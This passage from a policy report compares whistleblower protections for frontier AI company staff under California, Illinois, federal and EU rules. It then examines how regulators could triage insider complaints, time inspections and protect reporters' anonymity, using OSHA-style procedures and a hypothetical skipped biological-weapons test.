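SB 53 and SB 315 partly answer that complaint. Both protect safety-risk staff who warn of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a researcher can rarely calculate such a figure for a new kind of hazard, and that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. The risk from a model that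 could kill hundreds of people in separate accidents might not qualify either.

The Grassley bill has no casualty threshold. It covers a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, but AIWI reads it as applying only where the company has failed to "appropriately respond." On that reading, an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and the company could defend itself by citing any step it had taken, even a cosmetic one. Gitau and colleagues found no precedent for this condition in federal whistleblower law and would delete it. They would also add violations of state AI laws, since the bill covers only federal law and the states have written most of the rules so far.

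Section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law only and does not mention danger. It may still protect employees who report danger, because it also covers disclosures of the kind described in the statute for federal civil servants. That statute includes reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" and violations of "any law." A court would have to decide whether rules written for government staff apply to a private lab, and employees would not know the answer until someone was fired and took the case to court.

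The EU Directive protects reports of breaches, so reporting a danger alone is not enough. That limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who shows that a provider is ignoring a serious danger has usually also shown a breach. The American laws mostly require a company to follow its own framework, so a company can comply while ignoring a danger that its framework doesn't mention.

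### Who may receive a report

Under Section 20 of the Illinois law, a covered employee may report to:

- the state's emergency management agency;
- the Attorney General, including through the office's existing Workplace Rights Hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Adding the emergency management agency improves on California's law, under which safety-risk staff cannot take a report about catastrophic danger to the office that receives companies' incident reports. The list omits journalists and the public. "Federal authority" is undefined, and the Institute doubts that the same phrase in California's law covers members of Congress. Both federal texts explicitly name Congress.

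The EU Directive goes furthest, letting people go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. AIWI wants a similar clause in the Grassley bill.

None of the five lists the outside auditor. That is an odd omission in Illinois, whose audit depends on staff answering questions candidly.

### Two conversations with an auditor

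Suppose an auditor visits a developer's Chicago office in the spring of 2028 and interviews two people who know that the company skipped a biological-weapons test its framework promised.

A salaried safety researcher is plainly a covered employee. Section 20 does not protect what the researcher tells the auditor, but Section 90 of the same law adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the AI law. The new sentence does not specify who must receive the disclosure, while the act's main reporting clauses all do. A court could reasonably conclude that the legislature meant to protect reports to anyone, including an auditor. No court has considered this question because the law does not take effect until January 2027.

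A small change in the facts would remove the protection. Suppose the company ran the test, got an alarming result and released the model anyway, as its framework allowed. The researcher would then be reporting a danger, not a violation, and the new sentence would not apply. The Whistleblower Act protects reports of danger only when they go to a public authority or to someone such as a supervisor, an officer or a board member. A supervisor at an organization under contract with the employer also counts, if that person passes the information on to the employer. An auditor works under such a contract but is not a supervisor under the act, because an auditor neither directs the employee's work nor has managerial authority to correct the problem.

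The other person is a contractor who tries to break the model's safeguards. Section 20 covers only employees. Under the Whistleblower Act, a contractor is an employee unless three things are all true: the worker is free from the company's control, the work is outside the company's usual business or away from all its premises, and the worker has an independent trade. A contractor who works from home, chooses the methods and has several clients meets all three, so the company could end the contract the day after the contractor reports the skipped test. A contractor who sits in the Chicago office and takes orders from a manager is legally an employee and has the same protection as the researcher.

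Both would be safer reporting to the Attorney General before speaking to the auditor. The independent contractor would gain no added protection under the Whistleblower Act, but the researcher could then link any dismissal to a report that the law clearly protects. The researcher could also argue that a company that punishes people for answering an auditor has denied the auditor the access that Section 10 guarantees.

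Most frontier AI staff work in California, and Illinois courts presume that Illinois statutes do not apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly says so. A researcher in San Francisco who speaks to the Illinois auditor would probably have to rely on California law, which protects reports to agencies, managers and certain colleagues.

Two of the three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn said they were fired over their contacts with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. None of the five texts clearly protects a conversation with an evaluator, though the new sentence in the Illinois text comes closest.

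It may also protect the auditor's own staff. Because it refers to "any violation" of the AI law, not only violations by the employer, it would stop an audit firm with employees in Illinois from punishing one of them for telling the state what the audit found. It would not stop the developer from hiring a different firm the following year.

### The internal channel

Large frontier developers in Illinois must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that the company poses a catastrophic danger or has violated the law. The developer must then:

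1. send the person a monthly update on the investigation and on any action taken;
2. share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter;
3. keep the report from any officer or director whom it accuses.

Sending monthly replies to an anonymous employee requires a two-way system, such as a mailbox that the employee opens with a case number. Investigators can also use it to ask follow-up questions, which they cannot do with an unsigned letter.

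The quarterly rule may matter more, because it makes it hard for directors to claim ignorance later. But directors might not see a report made in early January until the end of March. The law also doesn't set a deadline for finishing the investigation or require the company to pass the report to the state. Someone who believes that a release next week is dangerous would do better to call the hotline.

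Anonymity is also hard to preserve. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies could often work out who made a report, especially if only safety-risk staff can use the channel. Neither California nor Illinois expressly forbids them to try. Removing the name does little to protect the reporter if the report describes a test that four people worked on. The law also leaves "reasonable" undefined, so a company could let its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, run the channel.

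California lets employees use the channel if they act in good faith, but protects them only if they have reasonable cause. An honest employee with thin evidence could use the channel properly, be identified and have no claim. Illinois copied both standards, but its Whistleblower Act requires only good faith for protection, which largely solves this problem.

The bigger weakness in Illinois is enforcement. The yearly audit covers only Section 10, so no auditor has to check whether the reporting channel works. Section 25 lists the duties that carry fines but leaves out Section 20, which requires the channel, so a developer that never set one up would face no stated penalty.

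Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending one each year that each of them acknowledges. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counts the equivalent notice and the internal channel among the strengths of California's law.

### Silencing contracts

AI companies have used contracts to keep former staff quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI released former staff from most of these agreements. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and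 Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the contracts required staff to waive their right to federal whistleblower awards and get permission before giving information to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

The Illinois law forbids a developer to make or enforce any policy or contract that "prevents" a covered employee from reporting to the recipients listed in Section 20. It also bans contracts that prevent reports protected by the general Whistleblower Act. A company could still argue that a clause like OpenAI's did not prevent reporting, because employees could speak if they were willing to lose their shares. The employee could reasonably reply that the Whistleblower Act defines retaliation to include any action outside employment "that would dissuade a reasonable worker" from reporting.

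Neither Illinois ban mentions contractors, and the law lets a developer bind its auditor to confidentiality.

In the federal texts, by contrast, Section 113 provides that no contract can waive an employee's rights, including one that sends disputes to private arbitration. The section lets an employee defeat a gag clause in court but does not forbid the company to write one, and an employee who has not consulted a lawyer may believe the clause. AIWI would copy an SEC rule that forbids companies to impede reports.

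### Proof and remedies

An employee who is fired after reporting has to show that the report was the reason, while the company holds most of the evidence. California, the EU Directive and both federal texts shift part of the burden to the employer. Under the federal texts, the employee must show that the report was a "contributing factor," and AIWI would presume retaliation if the punishment came within 90 days. Illinois does not formally shift the burden, but its Whistleblower Act gives the employer a defense only if it acted "solely" on other grounds.

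The Illinois AI law rules out private lawsuits, so employees have to sue under the state's Whistleblower Act. Under that act, a court can order reinstatement, back pay with interest, legal fees, up to $10,000 in additional damages and a $10,000 penalty payable to the employee. The Attorney General can also sue and seek a penalty of up to $10,000 for each repeat violation within five years.

These sums are small beside pay at an AI company. An engineer might earn $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares each year, and spend a year out of work after being fired. Back pay based on salary alone, plus the two Illinois payments, would come to $320,000 before interest. Double back pay under the federal texts would be $600,000. Unless the court also counts the shares, either amount leaves the engineer worse off than staying silent would have. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested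 shares as unsettled and want the Grassley bill to name them. Illinois courts have some room to count shares, because the act provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole."

AIWI also proposes fining the company up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue per violation. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, that is up to $50 million, or 5,000 times California's maximum of $10,000. The proposal may be too blunt for a dispute about one manager's conduct, but $10,000 is too little to deter a large developer.

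Section 113 requires an employee to complain to the Labor Department first and lets them go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. The draft allows up to six years to bring the court case, but it takes its rules for the first complaint from an aviation law with a 90-day deadline. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the claim.

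### Why the coverage is narrow

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 limited who was eligible for protection and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. Letters in the legislature's files show that opponents had strongly objected to the broader early version, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the newspaper he could not recall the reasons for the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved. "Illusion" is a little strong, since every employee in California can still report a violation of SB 53, but it fits better for the many engineers who might want to report a danger.

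There is no official explanation for the narrow coverage, but there are arguments for it. The Institute for Law & AI, though critical of the limit, accepts that the people responsible for handling safety incidents are probably the best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. With wide coverage, officials might spend their time on complaints from people who had misunderstood a test. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* adds that California already had significant general protections, and warns that the new ones have serious side effects. Expertise justifies reading some reports first, but it is a weak reason to let a company fire other people who report honestly.

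Trade secrets are a bigger concern, because a report on a dangerous model may have to describe how the developer built it. Since 2016, federal law has addressed much of this concern by protecting people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The protection does not cover reports to an auditor or reports of a danger that breaks no law.

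The states also have to keep the reports secret once they receive them. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Illinois tried to do the same, but its exemption refers to reports "made under Section 30," which covers the law's relationship to other laws, while the protections for employees are in Section 20. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, and other exemptions may apply, but the Illinois legislature should correct it before January, for developers' sake as much as whistleblowers'.

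### What makes employees speak

Nobody has measured what persuades AI staff to report safety problems, so the evidence comes from other industries.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* that when US states raised unemployment benefits, which makes being fired less costly, employees filed more safety complaints with the federal workplace safety regulator. States change these benefits for reasons that have little to do with safety at any one workplace. The study covers industrial hazards and workers whose benefits would replace a large part of their lost income. Unemployment pay would mean little to the engineer in the example above, whose main worry would be losing the shares. If the mechanism is the same, protecting shares should encourage more reports than adding another $10,000 penalty would.

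Employees have some reason to fear retaliation. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of them. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The sample includes only frauds that became public, so it misses cases that companies resolved quietly and may overstate the usual risk of reporting.

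Internal channels look useful, though the evidence is weaker. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million hotline reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and about 20 percent lower settlements over the next three years, so a busy hotline was not a sign of a badly run company. But well-run companies may simply encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits, so the study cannot show that hotlines caused the difference. Most of the reports also concerned ordinary workplace matters that a manager could fix, whereas a report that a company's most valuable model is unsafe would meet far more resistance.

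### Paying for reports

None of the five texts provides for paying people who report, but some US laws do. Under the SEC's program, a whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The False Claims Act lets private people sue companies that defraud the government and keep a share of the money recovered.

Dyck and colleagues compared health care, where the government pays many of the bills and such lawsuits are common, with other industries. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. But health care may differ in other ways, such as how easily a billing clerk can see a false claim. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has a better design because it uses federal appeals court decisions that made it easier or harder to win a reward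 in some parts of the country. Where the incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, and a larger share ended in settlements. This is evidence that money does not mainly attract unfounded claims.

Rewards would be hard to copy in Illinois, where the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. A 30 percent share would be at most $300,000, less than a third of the engineer's yearly pay. The federal bill's daily fines would allow rewards of $6 million to $18 million for a 60-day lapse, which is 10 to 30 percent of the maximum fine. But a fine that grows every day would give an employee a reason to wait before reporting. Congress could reduce that temptation by capping the reward, or by cutting it for anyone who knew of a lapse and delayed reporting it.

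A reward also depends on a fine, and a fine depends on a violation, so a researcher who reports a dangerous model that breaks no rule would get nothing, however valuable the warning. Protection from dismissal matters more to that researcher than any payment, and so does access to an official who knows enough about AI to understand the warning.

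## Deciding what to do with a complaint

Legal protection can help an insider get a warning out of a company, but an official then has to judge how urgent it is and decide whether to send an inspector. No frontier AI law sets out how to do this, but older regulators have manuals for it. One of the most detailed is the complaint chapter of the *Field Operations Manual*, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, wrote for its staff. The state agencies that inspect nursing homes and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have their own procedures, which differ from OSHA's on when a letter to the company is enough instead of an inspection.

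### Taking the complaint and protecting the name

OSHA treats a complaint as formal if it is written, signed by a current employee or an employee's representative, such as a union or lawyer, and alleges a danger or violation that could harm employees. A phone call, an unsigned note or a letter from a former employee is a non-formal complaint. News reports and tips from the police or other agencies count as "referrals" and can also lead to an inspection.

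Signing a complaint gives the employee more rights. If OSHA declines to inspect after a formal complaint, it must give its reasons in writing, and the employee can ask for a review. An officer who takes a call from a current employee must explain these rights, and the caller can have five working days to sign the complaint. Staff check the mailbox for online complaints every day.

The officer also asks exactly what the hazard is and how the caller knows about it. An official taking an AI complaint would also need to know which model it concerns, which promise in the frontier AI framework the company broke, when the model is due out, and how many other people know about the problem. That number affects how easily a visit could expose the person who complained.

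If the employee asks, OSHA withholds their name and any other identifying information from the employer, even when the complaint is signed. OSHA still knows who complained, so it can call back with questions.

The Illinois AI law requires an anonymous channel inside the company, but it does not bar officials from telling a developer who called the state's hotline. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report "confidentially" and limit access to their reports to officials who need to see them.

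### Sorting complaints by urgency

State agencies rank nursing home complaints by priority. The top level, "immediate jeopardy," covers serious danger that may be ongoing. NursingHome411's *Summary of Complaint Handling Requirements for State Survey Agencies* (2022) gives two examples: alleged abuse of a resident who may still be unprotected, and the eviction of a resident to an unsafe place. In April, the federal agency CMS (2026) published guidance with more examples. The next level, high priority, covers violations that may already have harmed a resident.

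OSHA has a list of nine grounds for an inspection, and one is normally enough. They include:

- a valid formal complaint;
- a claim that a violation exposes employees to potentially serious harm;
- an employer's inadequate or false reply to an earlier letter;
- a record of willful or repeated violations in the past five years;
- a request from OSHA's whistleblower investigators, after an employee says the employer punished them for raising a safety problem.

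Before any inspection, the local director must also find reasonable grounds to believe that a hazard or violation exists. If the director finds none, OSHA takes no further action and records why.

Timing and credibility would be better grounds for ranking AI complaints than severity, because a reporter could describe almost any lapse in testing a frontier model as a step toward catastrophe. A complaint that someone is copying a model's weights, or that a company is about to release an untested model, should come before one about last year's paperwork. The person who was supposed to run a test should also get priority over a colleague who only heard about the problem.

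### A letter, a records request or a visit

If a complaint meets none of the nine grounds, OSHA conducts an "inquiry" instead of visiting. It calls the employer, confirms the allegation by letter and asks for a reply within five working days, with supporting documents such as measurements or photographs. It also asks the employer to post the letter where all employees can read it, and to give copies of the letter and the reply to any union or safety committee.

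OSHA then tells the complainant what the employer replied. An employee who thinks the reply is false can dispute it in a signed letter, which turns the complaint into a formal one. The procedure takes OSHA little work, and this check makes it more reliable because the complainant knows the workplace. If the employer doesn't reply, or replies inadequately, OSHA schedules an inspection.

An AI regulator could use the same letter to request the records of a named test. An honest company could send these within an hour, but a dishonest one could spend five days inventing them, so the regulator should also ask for the original log from the system that ran the test.

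The NRC is more careful about involving the company. A review board of its own staff decides how to handle each allegation. The NRC can ask a plant operator to look into the matter, but it generally avoids doing so if the request would reveal the source or go to the managers the source has accused. AI regulators should copy this rule, because a letter to the developer about one test on one model may identify the person who complained.

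Under the April guidance, a state agency needs advance approval from CMS to investigate a nursing home complaint off-site. That makes sense because an inspector has to see the residents. Much of the evidence at an AI company is in logs, so an off-site investigation is easier to justify there.

### The visit, the reply and closing the case

When a signed complaint alleges a serious hazard, OSHA normally starts its inspection within five working days of the signature. Other complaint inspections start "as soon as resources permit." The inspector may examine only matters closely related to the allegation unless there is probable cause to look further.

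With some exceptions, nursing home inspectors must now carry out a complaint visit on two consecutive days, starting on the day they enter, according to Consumer Voice's *Summary of Chapter 5 & 7 Updates of the State Operations Manual* (2026). The rule should make it harder for an agency to meet a deadline by showing up briefly and finishing weeks later.

After an inspection, OSHA sends the complainant a letter that addresses each allegation with either the citation it issued or its reason for not issuing one. After an inquiry, OSHA cannot close the case until it has verified that the employer fixed the hazard. For a skipped safety test, the equivalent would be to keep the case open until the company has run the test and a responsible manager has reviewed the result.

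### Whether agencies meet their own deadlines

Agencies miss deadlines when they are short of staff. In a 2020 report, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that from 2016 to 2018 states continued to miss the deadlines for investigating nursing home complaints. The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that OSHA received 15 percent more complaints in the early months of the pandemic than in the same period of 2019 but carried out half as many inspections.

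The rules also keep changing without new funding, as with the June 2026 revision of the complaint chapter in CMS's *State Operations Manual* (2026). CMS can still see delays, because its *State Operations Manual* (2025) includes a tracking system for complaints and a section on how its regional offices monitor the states. OSHA's wording makes failure harder to measure, because an agency that "normally" starts within five working days, or starts when resources permit, can be late without breaking a rule.

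An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to cover, but it would need people who understand the complaints. Illinois should be able to pay for them. Section 18 of its law requires each large developer to pay a proportionate share of the emergency management agency's costs of administering the law, so the agency could hire someone to read complaints and charge the companies for it. However, the Attorney General runs the hotline, and it is not clear that the fees could pay for staff there.

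### What officials must do under the American AI laws

Illinois law does not require any official to act on an insider's report. The emergency management agency and the Attorney General "shall" review incident reports from developers and "may" review those from members of the public. Both kinds of report concern critical safety incidents, which mostly involve death or injury. An employee can call the Workplace Rights Hotline about a skipped test, but the law does not require anyone to log, answer or investigate the call.

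The public might also never learn about complaints or how the agency handled them. Starting in 2029, the agency must publish an annual report with anonymized information about the incidents it or the Attorney General has reviewed, but it doesn't have to report how many complaints employees made or what happened to them.

The AI law requires every large developer to name a contact person responsible for receiving inquiries from the agency and other government bodies, so an official could send an OSHA-style letter to the right person on the day a complaint arrives. But the developer has no stated duty to reply, and the law gives officials no general power to demand records. The Attorney General would have to use powers from other laws or file a lawsuit and seek the records through the court.

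The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives also uses "shall" for developers' reports and "may" for the public's, so the Commerce Department could ignore a report that an insider files through the public channel. That channel accepts only reports of critical safety incidents, so an insider could use it to report a loss of control but not a skipped test.

One reason to give officials some discretion is that a few persistent people could take up all of an inspector's time if the law required an inspection after every message. But officials can read and answer every message without inspecting every company. OSHA staff review every online complaint, at least to see whether it falls within the agency's jurisdiction, and can still decide not to visit. Illinois could require officials to review every message by changing "may" to "shall", and could also require a reply within a week to anyone who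 leaves contact information.

### Routes into the EU AI Office

The European Union has more routes for complaints about AI than either American text provides. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists four. Complaints made through the first three in the table can reach the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and those made through the last go to national authorities.

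| Route | Who uses it | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower report | Someone who learned of a breach through work | The AI Act sets no deadline for the AI Office; national authorities must acknowledge a report within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months, or 6 in justified cases |
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office | The Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, but does not have to |
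| Downstream complaint | A company that builds its product on someone else's model | The AI Act sets no duty to investigate and no deadline |
| Complaint to a national authority | Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act | The authority must take it into account in its product checks, which mainly concern AI systems, not the models behind them |

The deadlines for whistleblower reports come from the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which is addressed to member states and doesn't clearly bind the AI Office, an EU body. A researcher who reports to a national authority can therefore expect an answer within a fixed time, but that authority would probably have to pass a complaint about a model to the AI Office. The Office has its own whistleblowing channel for AI, which Gitau and colleagues describe as the first in the world. Karl Koch, who worked on the AI Whistleblower Initiative's analysis of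 the Grassley bill, advised on the channel.

A qualified alert should be the hardest of the three to ignore, because it comes from experts the Commission selected. It must set out the facts and the reasons for concern. A downstream company can also be a useful source, since it may notice that a model doesn't behave as documented. But it sees the product from outside and would rarely know that the developer had skipped an internal test.

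The AI Act gives the Commission discretion over its response even to serious incidents involving general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with the rules for high-risk AI systems, which explicitly require authorities to respond.

That discretion depends on staff. The AI Office reportedly had 125 people in late 2025, against a target of 140, and their work ranges from robotics to research funding. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice proposed 100 people for the AI safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at the Office at $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at the evaluator METR. Assessing a complaint about how a lab elicited a model's abilities takes someone who has done that work, and such people can earn several times as much elsewhere.

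### Whether the auditor sees the complaint

In Illinois, an auditor might never learn that anyone had complained, because the audit covers neither the internal complaint channel nor the state's hotline. An auditor could still ask to see some complaints, such as a report of a skipped test, which clearly bears on whether the developer followed its framework. But the developer could withhold complaints on other subjects, and it would decide which complaints those were.

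Officials would also find it hard to tell the auditor about a complaint, because they might not know who the auditor is until the audit report comes out. The disclosure statement that each large developer files does not have to name the auditor. But the emergency management agency decides what goes on the form, so it could ask for the auditor's name and the planned audit dates without a change to the law.

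The federal bill is more promising for very large developers because their licensed assessors, the IVOs, would also judge governance. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these assessments and could require every IVO to read the company's internal complaints. But the bill does not require developers to have a complaint channel, so there might be no complaints to read.

Regulators could connect complaints and audits in several ways, each with its own risks.

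| Link | What it would add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor reads the developer's complaint log, with names removed | Finds complaints that managers closed without investigating | Details may identify the reporter, and staff may stop using the channel |
| The auditor sends a test complaint through the channel | Shows whether anyone replies and how fast | Wastes investigators' time, and fails if managers know it is coming |
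| Officials give the auditor a list of subjects to check | Points the auditor to the right records | The developer pays the auditor and may guess why it is asking |
| Employees complain directly to the auditor | Uses the trust that an interview can build | The law may not protect the employee, and a contract may stop the auditor from passing the complaint on |
| The audit report gives the number of complaints and how long each took | Lets outsiders spot a neglected channel | A low number looks good, so managers may discourage complaints |

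The complaint log is the best place for an auditor to start. A large developer might get a few dozen safety complaints a year, so an auditor could read all of them in a few days and check what the company did about each. If a company with hundreds of safety staff had no complaints in its log, that would more likely mean that people don't trust the complaint channel than that nobody has had a concern.

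Officials could usefully give the auditor a list of subjects to check if they kept it broad. If someone reported a missing biological-weapons test on a particular model, for example, officials could suggest checking all the dangerous-capability tests for every release that year. The auditor would find that the test was missing without learning that anyone had complained. This would take longer, which is acceptable in a yearly audit but not when a release is days away.

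OSHA's whistleblower investigators can ask for a safety inspection when an employee reports retaliation. A frontier AI law could allow the same. If a safety researcher alleged that a company fired them for objecting to a release, inspectors could check the tests on that model while the employment dispute continued. Under the current Illinois law, the state could spend a year examining the dismissal without anyone looking at the model.

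### A skipped test, nine days before release

Suppose it is 2028 and a large developer's framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. On a Monday, a researcher on the testing team learns that managers have skipped the test for a model due out nine days later, on a Wednesday. The table shows how the researcher's complaint would be handled under the Illinois rules, under the July text of the FRONTIER Act as if Congress had passed it, and under OSHA's timetable applied to AI. For the federal column, the developer is very large and already has an IVO.

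| Day | Illinois | FRONTIER Act | OSHA-style rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The researcher calls the hotline; nobody has a duty to act | The researcher tells the IVO, which has no duty to take complaints | The researcher signs a complaint; the agency keeps the name secret |
| 1 (Tuesday) | The Attorney General may contact the company, which need not reply | The IVO asks for the test records; the company can be fined for refusing | The agency finds reasonable grounds and plans a visit |
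| 4 (Friday) | Nothing due | The IVO determines that its earlier favorable finding no longer holds | An inspector may already have seen the records |
| 7 (Monday) | Nothing due | If the IVO also found an imminent catastrophic risk on Friday, it must have told the Secretary of Commerce by now | The visit should normally have started by now |
| 9 (Wednesday) | The company releases the model and a summary of its risk assessments | Same, unless an order or court stops it | Same, unless the company agrees to wait or a court stops it |
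| 11 (Friday) | Nothing due | Deadline for the IVO's supplemental report | The inspector may still be writing up the findings |
| About 30 | First monthly update, if the researcher also used the internal channel | The developer's response reaches the Commerce Department by day 32 | The case stays open until the company has run the test |

#### Illinois

The hotline call could still lead the company to run the test. If someone in the Attorney General's office phones on Tuesday, managers might run it rather than risk a public dispute. But if they refuse, the state can do little before the release. The law lets the Attorney General sue for a fine afterwards but gives no official an express power to block a model.

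The company could also argue that it hasn't broken any promise yet. If the framework requires the test only "before release," there is no violation until day 9. This could weaken the researcher's protection, because part of Section 20 covers reports that the developer "has violated" the law. The researcher would be safer also describing the problem as a danger, or relying on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which requires only a good-faith belief. Legislators could close this gap by protecting reports of violations that are about to happen.

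On day 9, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments for the new model, including the results. An official who knows about the complaint can then check whether the summaries include the biological test, though customers will already be using the model. If the company describes a test it never ran, it has made a false statement, which is easier to prove than a poor safety decision.

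#### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would give officials much stronger powers, but its reporting timetable is too slow for this case. An IVO has seven days to submit a supplemental report. If it uses all seven, it must reach its conclusion by day 2 for the report to arrive by the release date. An IVO that reached its conclusion on Friday and wrote quickly could report on Monday, which would leave the department two days.

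An emergency order would be faster. If the Secretary of Commerce preliminarily determined that releasing the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a provisional order could suspend the release for up to 45 days, starting as soon as the company received it. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, which here could mean running the test. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million a day.

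However, a skipped test shows only that the company has not checked whether its model is dangerous. The Secretary would need other evidence for an emergency order, such as alarming results from an earlier version of the model. Without it, an injunction is the better tool. Under the bill, the Attorney General could ask a court to make a developer comply with its own framework, without having to show that a catastrophe was near. The request would have to be based on the developer's failure to follow its framework, because the bill lets the federal government restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The "before release" problem could also come up with an injunction.

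If the developer were large but not very large, it would have no IVO. The researcher could write to the Commerce Department or the Justice Department, but neither would have to reply.

#### OSHA-style rules

Under OSHA's timetable, an inspector would normally be at the company by day 7 and could ask for a single document, the result of the biological test. That would leave two days to argue about the release before it happened. This schedule depends on the researcher signing the complaint on the first day. If the researcher phoned on Monday and took the full five working days to sign, the visit could start as late as day 14, five days after the release.

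A letter would be riskier. If the agency sent it on Tuesday, the company's reply would be due the following Tuesday, day 8. If the reply were evasive, the agency would have one day left to arrange a visit.

An inspector could not stop the release alone. Even OSHA has to ask a federal court to halt work that puts employees in imminent danger. The strongest arrangement for this case would combine OSHA's deadline for starting a visit with the federal bill's injunction. Lawmakers could also tie the deadline to the release date, so that a visit must start within five working days or by three working days before the release, whichever comes first. In this example, the visit would start by Friday, day 4.

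### How a visit can expose the reporter

Withholding a complainant's name does little to protect them if the timing and scope of the inspection narrow down who complained. If an inspector arrives four days after the complaint and asks only for the missing test, managers will know that someone on the testing team reported it. If four people knew that the company had skipped the test, managers have about a one in four chance of guessing which of them complained. If one of the four objected in a meeting the week before, managers will suspect that person more than the others.

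Regular visits for other reasons make it harder for a developer to guess whether a complaint led to an inspection. Suppose that in any given week a complaint leads to a visit with probability c, and, independently, an inspector would have come anyway with probability r. When an inspector arrives, the probability that a complaint led to the visit is c / (c + (1 − c)r). The table uses c = 2 percent and assumes that inspectors ask the same questions on every visit.

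| Other visits | Chance that a complaint prompted this visit | Suspicion on each of four people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% |
| One a year, at a random time | 51% | 13% |
| Four a year, at random times | 21% | 5% |

The percentages depend on the invented value of c, but the pattern holds for any value. A yearly audit whose date the company helped to set would provide no cover for an inspection prompted by a complaint, because managers would know that a visit in any other week was unusual.

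The assumption about what inspectors ask matters as much as the number of visits. If inspectors normally review governance and then one day ask for a single test file, the change exposes the reporter. They could avoid this by asking at every visit for the complete test records of the next planned release. The request would then reveal nothing, and it would be worth making even without a complaint.

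OSHA allows local directors to add a complaint they would otherwise handle by letter to an inspection that is already scheduled or under way. This hides the complaint well, but it works only if a visit is due soon. When a complaint is the reason for the visit, OSHA requires the inspector to stay close to the allegation, which protects the employer from a broad search for unrelated violations but also shows the employer what the complaint was about. A law for AI inspections could let inspectors look at a model's full testing record whenever they have grounds to look at one test.

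Under the federal bill, the Commerce Department could also help hide that a complaint prompted a request for records. It could use its power to order extra assessments to request the same records, in the same week, from every very large developer about to release a model. If there were three such developers, managers at each would have a reasonable alternative explanation for the request. Two of the assessments would be unnecessary, though, and each would cost money and take up safety staff's time.

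The official who takes the complaint should explain these risks to the reporter before anyone contacts the company. If the model is a month from release, the reporter may prefer to wait for a broader visit. In the nine-day case there is no time to wait, so the reporter should choose between a quick visit with little cover and no visit at all, unless the danger is serious enough for the agency to act regardless. An official who dropped the complaint to protect the reporter would defeat the reporter's purpose. Before a quick visit, the reporter should have a dated, written record of the complaint, which would help to prove retaliation if the company guessed who made it.

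## Unannounced inspection of technical work

Besides hiding who complained, visits at random times prevent a developer from planning around the inspector. Mine inspectors routinely arrive without warning, and European law requires surprise audits of companies that make medical devices. No frontier AI law requires unannounced inspections, and the methods that work in a mine or a factory do not transfer easily to a software company.

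### What surprise adds

In the earlier example, a lapse lasts two months, and an inspector who visits during it has a 60 percent chance of noticing it. If the lapse is accidental, yearly visits on a known date have a 10 percent chance of catching it. If managers can choose when it happens, they can fit it between two visits, and the chance falls to zero.

Now suppose the inspector visits at random, once a year on average, with a visit equally likely on every day, however recent the last one was. Visits that would detect the lapse then occur at an average rate of 0.6 a year, or 0.1 in two months. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent. This chance is the same whether the lapse is accidental or planned, because no date is safer than any other.

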